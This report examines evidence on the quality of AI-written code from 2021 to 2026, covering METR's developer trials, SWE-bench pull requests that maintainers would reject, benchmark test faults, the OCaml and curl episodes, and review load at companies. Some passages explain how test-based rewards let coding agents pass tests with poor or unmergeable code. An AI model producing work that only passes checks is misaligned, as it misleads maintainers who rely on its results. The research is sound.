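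The timing doesn't fit very well either. In 2022 the share of moved lines fell from 24.8% to 20.5%, although by the report's estimate only 5% to 10% of developers used Copilot that year. Unless those developers wrote a disproportionate amount of the code, the share would have fallen only to about 22% even if they had all stopped moving code, so something else must have contributed to the drop. GitClear also had a commercial interest in the result, and its first report ends by recommending tools like the company's own.

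GitHub, whose interest was the opposite of GitClear's, concluded from a randomized trial that Copilot improved code quality. Experienced Python developers wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews, 104 of them with Copilot and 98 without. Those with Copilot were 53% more likely to pass all ten tests. Reviewers who didn't know which programs involved Copilot found one readability problem per 18.2 lines with it and one per 16.0 lines without it, and they rated the Copilot programs 2% to 4% better on readability, reliability, maintainability and concision. GitHub did not identify the model in its account. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect than GitClear's trends, but developers writing a small new program have little existing code to duplicate, and nobody had to maintain these programs a year later.

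Early models did not always write too much code. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) compared several models' code with reference solutions to short programming exercises. The models typically used fewer lines but wrote more complex code, although Claude 3's code tended to be both shorter and simpler. *code_transformed* (2025) found that human-written code scored lowest on a standard maintainability formula in C and C++, and second lowest in Python. Such formulas measure one piece of code at a time, so a new function can score well even if it repeats one already in the project. GitClear's figures suggest this kind of needless length.

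### Comments that don't give reasons

Comments, the notes in code that the computer ignores, are a form of documentation, and the evidence mostly contradicts any complaint that early models left them out. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), an experiment with several models, people with AI autocomplete added an average of 0.85 comments to the code they were given, compared with 0.41 for people without AI. The researchers suggest that this is because programmers often write a comment to tell the model what they want and because the models comment heavily. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) also found frequent comments in programs by Claude 3 Haiku, CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to LeadDev, Google's 2024 DORA report on software teams associated greater use of AI with better documentation.

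Human programmers had not set a high standard for commenting code. Those studied in *COMCAT* (2024) wrote very few comments to explain variables or branches, and *Code Needs Comments* (2024) found few comments in a large collection of code used to train models.

A more convincing complaint is that the comments didn't explain why the code was written the way it was. Suppose a program waits 30 seconds between requests to a supplier's server. The comment "Wait 30 seconds" is useless because it repeats the code. "The supplier blocks anyone who sends more than two requests a minute" gives the next programmer a reason not to shorten the wait. A model can write only the first comment unless someone has told it about the supplier's limit, which isn't in the code.

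Sometimes programmers had no reason of their own for a choice. Several of Perry's participants used a cryptography library simply because the assistant had suggested it. If they had said so in a comment, a reviewer would have known to look more closely.

Counting comments cannot settle this, because a count treats the two comments about the supplier as equal. GitHub's reviewers looked for missing documentation, but GitHub combined it with eight other faults in a single score. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, incorrect programs had more comments than correct ones, perhaps because the models explained more when they were unsure. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that commenting habits did not correlate with correctness across 88 models. The problem was probably missing reasons more than missing comments, but these studies do not measure how often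 reasons were missing.

### Old results and newer models

These studies give good reason not to trust unchecked code from Codex or GPT-3.5, but they don't reliably predict the error rate of any later model. The share of insecure suggestions fell by about a quarter between the two tests of Copilot, and models available at the same time differed in how complex their code was. Pearce and colleagues kept copies of every suggestion because GitHub could change the model at any time, making the test impossible to repeat exactly. The standard for good code can also change. Copilot often protected passwords with MD5, which programmers once considered secure, because older projects on GitHub still used it.

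The way people used the models changed too. Copilot suggested a few lines and a person decided whether to keep them, so tests of those suggestions don't measure how well a coding agent does when it runs its own tests and corrects its mistakes. Later models may also have faults that nobody was looking for in 2021. In 2026 Harding told LeadDev that AI-written code increasingly hid errors instead of dealing with their causes. Each new model therefore needs testing on the work it will do.

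The findings about people may hold for longer than those about the models. Perry's participants were overconfident partly because the code ran and passed their tests, which code from better models will do more often. Stack Overflow's moderators did not have enough people to read the AI-written answers, and faster models do not increase human reading speed.

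## 2025 and early 2026: coding agents whose work passed tests but not review

During 2025 many programmers moved from tools that suggested the next few lines of code to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a new product with the same name as the company's 2021 model. An agent finds the relevant files itself, and if a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. The programmer may see nothing until the whole change is ready to submit as a pull request.

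In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". In a post on X he described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back to the model until they went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow, which he thought was acceptable for throwaway weekend projects. People soon applied the term to almost any programming with AI, but a programmer who reads and understands each change isn't vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. The practice does little harm in a program that its author will soon delete, but it causes trouble when the author submits the code to a project that other people maintain.

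### METR's trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools saved time for people who already knew their project well. The researchers work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

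Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Most of those who could used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more work done. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin toss and measuring how long they took, including any changes that reviewers asked for:

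> S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

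Screen recordings show that developers who were allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also said the model didn't use undocumented knowledge about the project. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which gives reviewers more to read.

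Becker and colleagues studied only sixteen people, all working on code they knew very well, so the results can't show how AI affects programmers in general. They say these results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown. Participants in Perry's earlier study were similarly overconfident about the security of their code.

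METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026, but it can't say how much.

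People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because agents make it quick to build things a project hardly needs, such as an interactive dashboard. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

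METR (2026) also estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts by seven of its staff. The estimates ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, but they relied on a language model's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR treats the result as a soft upper limit.

### Work that passed the tests but could not be merged

Developers in the first trial corrected the AI's work before submitting it, and the quality of their pull requests was similar with and without AI. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the same projects with nobody correcting its work. METR scored it with tests that the original human authors had written and the agent couldn't see, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found that none could be merged without more work.

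| Problem | Passed the tests (4 runs) | Failed the tests (11 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four submissions that passed, a third of the average time the original authors had needed for the whole task. This estimate is based on only four submissions and on METR staff's guesses about the maintainers' standards.

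In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had maintainers review pull requests (PRs) that AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and it scores an answer by running tests that came with the human fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which were written by AI.

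The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. They chose from three main reasons, listed here from least to most serious:

- The code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.
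- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't solve the problem, or it had bugs that the tests had missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. The maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's rejected submissions passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

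METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise a pull request after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't produce acceptable work, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The study is a good measure of what reaches a maintainer when someone submits an agent's first attempt without reading it.

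The evidence on progress is much weaker. METR found that the rate at which maintainers accepted the work rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the gap shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data, found that a flat line predicted acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year. The data cover only five models, which is too few to support that conclusion, and the newest dates from September 2025. METR's *Notes* list no repeat of the study up to 16 November 2026, so the finding that maintainers would refuse half the work may not hold for current models.

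### Why training on tests leaves these faults

Companies train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. The model attempts a programming task many times.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
3. Training adjusts the model to make attempts like those that scored 1 more likely.

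Suppose an agent has to add overtime to a payroll program that already has a function for rounding pay to the nearest cent. It could call that function or paste a copy of it into the new code. Both versions pass the tests and score 1, so the reward doesn't favour calling the function. It may even favour copying, because an agent that doesn't search the project for an existing function has fewer chances to go wrong. The copy causes trouble only when someone changes the rounding rule, and by then training is over, so the trouble can't lower the score.

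METR's *Research Update* includes a small example of this, a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The human author counted the characters with a function the project already had. METR's agent wrote its own routine to find where each character ended, and its code was nearly twice as long. The agent's code also calculated the number of characters by adding one to a count that can't be negative, then checked whether the result was zero. The result can never be zero, but the unnecessary check doesn't change the function's output, so no test of the output would reveal it.

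Documentation is even harder to reward this way, because a program can't easily test whether an explanation is clear. METR suggests that a language model could judge such qualities during training. If these judges prove reliable, the gap between test scores and maintainers' opinions may close. METR thinks agents are somewhat unlikely to need less documentation and tidiness than people do, because both become more useful as a project grows.

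Some newer benchmarks try to score these qualities directly. For FrontierCode, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks from their own projects and define what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* claims that even the most capable models struggle with these tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each submission is scored on weighted criteria and gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. This is closer to a maintainer's decision than a count of passed tests, although Cognition has an interest in how people measure agents because it sells one.

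### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which made those problems extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

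In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs show the types written in the code. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests loaded that function by name. The problem description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would fail.

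In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One human pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description included only the third. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

These faults affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models could solve the faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

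When maintainers in METR's study reviewed AI-written work that had failed the tests, they found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model often failed, and it checked whether the tests could reject a correct answer, while METR checked whether they had done so. METR's sample was also small, not random, and from only three projects.

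When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it already listed overly specific tests among the main weaknesses of the original SWE-bench, and three experts checked each problem to remove them. OpenAI later found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. It explained that these faults arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, and such tests may reject other correct solutions. A model taking a benchmark can't discuss its fix with a reviewer and then change the code or the test, as a human author can.

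### The 13,000-line pull request to OCaml

A maintainer may refuse AI-written work because it is faulty or because reviewing it would take too much time. Both reasons often apply, but a better model reduces faults much more than it reduces review time.

In November 2025 Joel Reymont, a developer who said he wasn't a compiler specialist, submitted a pull request of about 13,000 lines to `ocamlopt`, the native-code compiler for the programming language OCaml. Claude had written most of it. The new code made the compiler add debugging information to programs in the DWARF format. Programmers had long wanted the better debugging tools this would allow, but a 2016 attempt to add DWARF had not persuaded the maintainers. Stein (2025) quotes Reymont as saying that he "did not write a single line of code" but had guided the AI for several days.

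The maintainers declined it because of copyright worries, too few reviewers, and a poor fit with the way the project works, according to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*. The copyright question arose partly because OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, already had DWARF support. In response, Reymont asked an AI to compare the code and reported its claim that there were substantial differences. When someone questioned another of the AI's choices, he replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." Yet he had written on the OCaml forum that he owned the code and was responsible for supervising the AI.

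These reasons would apply even if the code had no bugs. Unless the maintainers were willing to rely on tests alone, someone would have to read the pull request. That would take 33 to 65 hours at 200 to 400 lines an hour, or three to six months if spread over the median Google developer's reviewing time. A compiler should be reviewed at the slower rate of 200 lines an hour because an error in it can affect every program it compiles. The maintainers would also have to keep the code working for years, and its author couldn't explain all of it. In his own thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont quotes a reviewer who said that the difficulty had always been finding an approach with a "reasonable maintenance burden". Producing the code faster didn't solve that problem.

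Other maintainers complained about contributors' behaviour as much as about the code. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, another discussion on the OCaml forum, one maintainer describes people who hide their use of AI. One contributor reorganised a pull request during review, which forced the reviewer to start again.

A contributor to LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, said that the AI-written code he was submitting was "of terrible quality" and that his latest pull request had attracted more than 100 comments. Nothing in the pull request showed that AI had written the code, and the project's rules didn't require him to say so. Another participant warned in *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* that reviewers would soon burn out if LLVM continued to accept both newcomers and AI-written contributions. Better code would have saved reviewers much of this work, because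 most review comments ask for changes.

### How curl closed its bug bounty

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software relies on it. In April 2019 the project began a *bug bounty*, paying people who reported genuine security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the scheme had found about 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000.

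By July 2025 the curl project was receiving about two reports a week. According to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop*, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% described a genuine flaw. Most of the useless reports were therefore not obviously the work of AI.

The AI-written reports often took longer to dismiss than a short bad report from a person. Stenberg, in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, describes invented flaws, invented function names and false alarms about common functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text and is dangerous only if the destination is too small. To rule out a report about `strcpy`, someone has to trace where the text comes from and check how much space the program has set aside. The reports were also long and elaborate, and a security team can't safely ignore a claim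 just because it is badly argued.

Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty while discouraging careless reports. He told LWN, a news site about free software, that he had asked people to declare AI use, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. Then in January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to 20, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. That was at least twice the previous year's rate.

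The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January. Stenberg said in his announcement, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, that the reports took "a serious mental toll" and that many people argued at length for their findings but rarely helped to improve curl. Ending the payments removed the incentive to send reports in bulk, but it also ended the rewards for the careful researchers who had found the 87 flaws.

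Stenberg did not blame AI alone. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A more accurate model would have helped curl more than OCaml, because most of curl's wasted time went on false claims. It would have helped less with people who could earn a reward and lost nothing by being wrong, since they had little reason to check any model's output.

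## 2026: more code than people can review

OCaml's maintainers could turn down a 13,000-line pull request because they had never asked for it. By 2026, many companies were urging their own programmers to submit far more AI-written code, and their reviewers had to deal with it.

### How much of the code AI writes

Outsiders can't check the highest figures, which come from companies that build the models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI was writing over 20% of their new code.

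Google's share seems to have grown quickly since then. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, found that AI's share of the code submitted at a large company rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026. They don't name the company, but all eight of them work at Google. They counted text from any AI tool, whether a programmer had accepted a one-line suggestion or an agent had written the whole change, so their figure is higher than a count of agents' work alone would be. They left out code whose origin the tools had not recorded.

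Public projects show much less AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organizations, most of them AI developers, and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. AI use often leaves no trace, so 17% is a minimum. Companies may also work differently on their private code, so this figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

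The largest single projects show the review problem more clearly than percentages do. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, involved 535,496 lines in the language Zig and took 11 days with one supervising engineer. Even at 400 lines an hour, reading that much code in 11 days would have taken the engineer about 122 hours a day. A port is one of the easier kinds of code to check without reading it, because the old program shows what the new one should do and some tests can run on both. Liu and colleagues describe a C compiler to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks, and they doubt that anyone could have reviewed all of it thoroughly.

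### Four ways to find AI-written code

How much this matters depends partly on how good the code is. To measure quality in real projects, researchers first have to identify the AI-written code, since a finished file rarely shows who wrote each line. Four research groups did this in different ways.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code with comments that credited one of 11 AI tools, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 7,471 whole files and 36,855 smaller pieces of this code, mostly functions, with human-written code of similar length in the same language, taken from the same project before its first marked use of AI. They then compared the AI and human code on 77 measures. When they checked samples by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were AI-written.

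AI coding tools often sign their changes as author or co-author in Git, the system in which most projects store their history. Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 of these signed *commits*, or recorded changes, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and ran static analysis on the affected files before and after each one. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems in total, 89% were *code smells*, patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain. About 14% of the reported problems in a sample checked by hand were false alarms.

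Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and those under three months old (21.3%). This suggests that projects remove most of these problems early or not at all, although the older and newer problems came from different commits. The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). Liu and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on human-written commits, so their figures can't show whether people would have done better.

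Tran and colleagues knew which code AI had written because their company's tools logged the origin of each piece of text as programmers worked. Their data cover 3.52 million changes, and the detailed analysis covers 10.46 million lines of C++. They compared AI-written code with human-written code from the same codebase. Programmers may have given AI different kinds of tasks than they did themselves, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

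Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, avoided this problem by having models write their own versions of existing functions. They took 787,562 Python, Java and C functions that people had published on GitHub, gave each function's opening line and description to three models, and compared the results with the original. The human and AI versions therefore had the same purpose, but the models couldn't see the rest of the project, run tests or revise their work.

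These studies provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. Mao's data stop at the end of 2025, and ChatGPT wrote most of the code in them. Liu and colleagues know which tool signed each commit but not which model version it ran. Tran and colleagues pooled a year of data from models that changed during that time and that they don't name. Improta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, a small open OpenAI model for C, and older coding models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for all three languages. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and static analysis flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. But they chose those tasks because earlier code for them had many problems, so the model should do better on ordinary work.

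### Where the studies disagree

Liu's study has no human code to compare with. The other three give conflicting answers on several points:

| | Mao and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Improta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | more in AI code | fewer warnings about naming and documentation | not measured |
| Copying and reuse | AI code has about half as much duplicated text | AI code has more loops and fewer calls to standard libraries | AI code is more repetitive in structure |
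| Length and branching | almost no difference | AI functions slightly shorter, AI changes much longer | AI functions about half as long, with fewer branches |
| Security | fewer alerts in AI code, but as many serious ones | not measured separately | more alerts in AI code in Python and Java, fewer serious ones in C |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Mao and colleagues found AI-written code by searching for comments about AI, so nearly every piece in their sample had such a comment in it or close by. People who credit a chatbot may also be more careful than average about documentation. The study's result on comments agrees with earlier experiments, but it isn't strong evidence by itself.

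Mao and colleagues could also hardly have found a large difference in length, because they matched each piece of AI-written code with human code within 20% of its length where possible. Since longer functions usually have more branches, this matching made the two groups more alike in complexity too.

Improta and colleagues did not control for length. Human functions averaged 12.8 lines in Python, 14.1 in Java and 26.4 in C, compared with 6.6, 7.8 and 11.4 for the models. The AI versions had 55% to 61% as many independent paths through the code. They also scored better than the human ones on a standard maintainability formula, but the researchers warn against trusting this result because shorter code scores higher on the formula. They think the models left out parts of the originals, such as error handling and input checks. That is plausible, since a two-sentence description seldom lists every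 error a function has to handle. A coding agent that can read the rest of the project may do better.

Mao's and Tran's findings on reuse are probably compatible, though they seem to conflict. In Mao's sample, 14% of lines in AI-written code were duplicates, compared with 28% in human-written code, and almost all of the difference came from text repeated across files. Tran and colleagues found that AI-written C++ had about twice as many loops and used the standard library, a collection of ready-made routines, much less. They report this reduction as 30% to 40% in their text, but the ratio of 0.4 in their table would mean 60%.

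Suppose a project has a function that removes repeated customers from a list. A programmer may copy it into a second file, and a duplication detector will flag the copy. A model may instead write a new loop that does the same job with different code. The detector finds no copy, but the project now has two routines to maintain. AI can therefore produce less duplicated text and still reuse less code. METR's example of an agent that wrote its own routine for counting characters fits this pattern.

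The security results are harder to reconcile. Mao and colleagues found 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.6 in human-written code, but the rate of serious alerts was the same, at about 0.5. AI-written code had more serious alerts than human-written code in C, and fewer in Python and Java. Improta and colleagues found the reverse in all three languages. They used a different security scanner and tested raw AI output, while developers had chosen and often edited the code in Mao's sample. A team therefore can't conclude from either study that AI-written code is safe in one language and dangerous in another.

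The studies also disagree about the size of changes. In Mao's sample, commits with AI-written code were smaller than human ones, but at Tran's company the median AI-written change was 89 lines and the median human change was 33. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment have often pasted in a single function, whereas Tran's data include agents that can edit several files. The larger changes are more typical of how companies now use AI, and they take longer to review.

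### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers treat the company as close to a best case.

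The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Other things changed at the company during those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Their main model is roughly:

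> log(pull requests this month) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + *a* × (1 if using AI, otherwise 0) + *b* × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The month effect covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or pressure to meet the target. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 is about 1.46, the model links AI to a 46% increase, not a doubling. This may be too high, because productive developers build up more AI-written lines and *b* partly reflects that. Two other methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods miss gains that grow with practice.

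The increase also varied with the age of the repository. Developers who began using AI submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase was not clearly different from zero. The newer repositories also used newer technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers:

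| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests tripled and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many had no human reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers can approve good code without comment after reading it carefully, but the steady three a month suggests that they had little more time for detailed review even as the amount of code grew.

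Other organizations show a similar pattern, though less consistently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by another person, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written work. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%, though it was 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents arrived, so AI explains only part of the difference.

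More pull requests do not necessarily mean more usable software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Review may be one of the steps that limited releases. But a project that releases monthly will probably keep that schedule even if each version contains twice as much new work, so the number of releases could understate the gain. Downloads don't have that problem, but they also depend on whether people wanted the new features.

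### What a flat revert rate can show

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts should become more common if reviewers are letting much worse code through. At He's company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share among individual developers' pull requests did not rise after they began using AI. In Tran's data, AI-written changes were reverted at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written ones. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

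But the rate can stay the same while the number of failures grows. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, its revert rate is 2%. If it later merges 3,000 and reverts 60, the rate is still 2%, but its users encounter three times as many failures. At He's company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while total pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs.

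A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Once other code depends on a change, repairing it is usually easier. At He's company, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while those for new features rose to 2.1 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. They found no clear sign that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written work.

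Two weeks may be too short to show a difference. Mao and colleagues also found little difference in the first week after a commit, but within 30 and 90 days AI-written code received more edits, from more people, than matched human code, and it took longer to stabilize. A small share of commits accounted for most of this extra work. Some of it may have been ordinary development, because a file that people are still extending also needs more edits.

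Some inefficiencies would probably never lead to a revert. Tran and colleagues tracked the processor time and memory that functions used in production. Over the year, processor use grew to 1.31 times its starting level for mostly AI-written functions and 1.25 times for human-written ones. Memory use grew to 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively. At Google's scale, a difference of 5% to 8% costs a great deal, but it doesn't make a program fail, so no one has an urgent reason to undo the change.

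More human review might not have prevented this. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between how long reviewers spent on inefficient code, or how often they sent it back, and whether it survived. When they told a model which inefficiencies to avoid, it produced 11% fewer of them on a test set of 50 functions. For this kind of fault, instructions to the model and automatic checks look more promising than more human review.

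Human reviewers caught other problems. At Tran's company, AI-written changes received 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before submitting as human-written ones, and they failed to build about 1.3 times as often. These figures aren't adjusted for size, and longer changes would attract more comments whoever wrote them. Still, the low revert rate describes code that people had already corrected, so it can't show what would happen if the company stopped reviewing. A better guide to that is He's company, which let human review decline. Its results are reassuring so far, but they cover less than a year, and no one measured security flaws, outages or how hard the code was to change.

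### The early complaints in 2026

Of the six complaints about early coding models, the one about *invented functions* has faded most. Coding agents run their programs and usually see the error at once. But they still make a related mistake. Liu and colleagues found 23,856 uses of undefined variables or other names, which made up most of the errors in their "correctness" category. In one case Devin passed on a value called `cache` that didn't exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. All the correctness errors came from 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total, so such mistakes are now rare, but a few commits contain a great many of them. None of the four studies measured invented packages.

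The complaint about *missing comments* was never well supported, and the newer evidence doesn't strengthen it. Nobody has yet measured whether the comments in AI-written code give reasons. There is one small hint in Tran's data, where the median AI-written change was nearly three times as long as the median human one but its description was only 6% longer. Reviewers therefore had less explanation for each line, though it isn't clear who wrote the descriptions or whether they were any good.

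*Duplication* has changed form. Mao's results suggest that AI-written code doesn't always contain more copied text than human code, as GitClear's trends had seemed to show. But Tran's data show that the underlying problem persists: models don't reuse a project's existing code. This may be harder to manage than copying was, because the usual tools for finding duplicates can't detect two routines that do the same job but are written differently.

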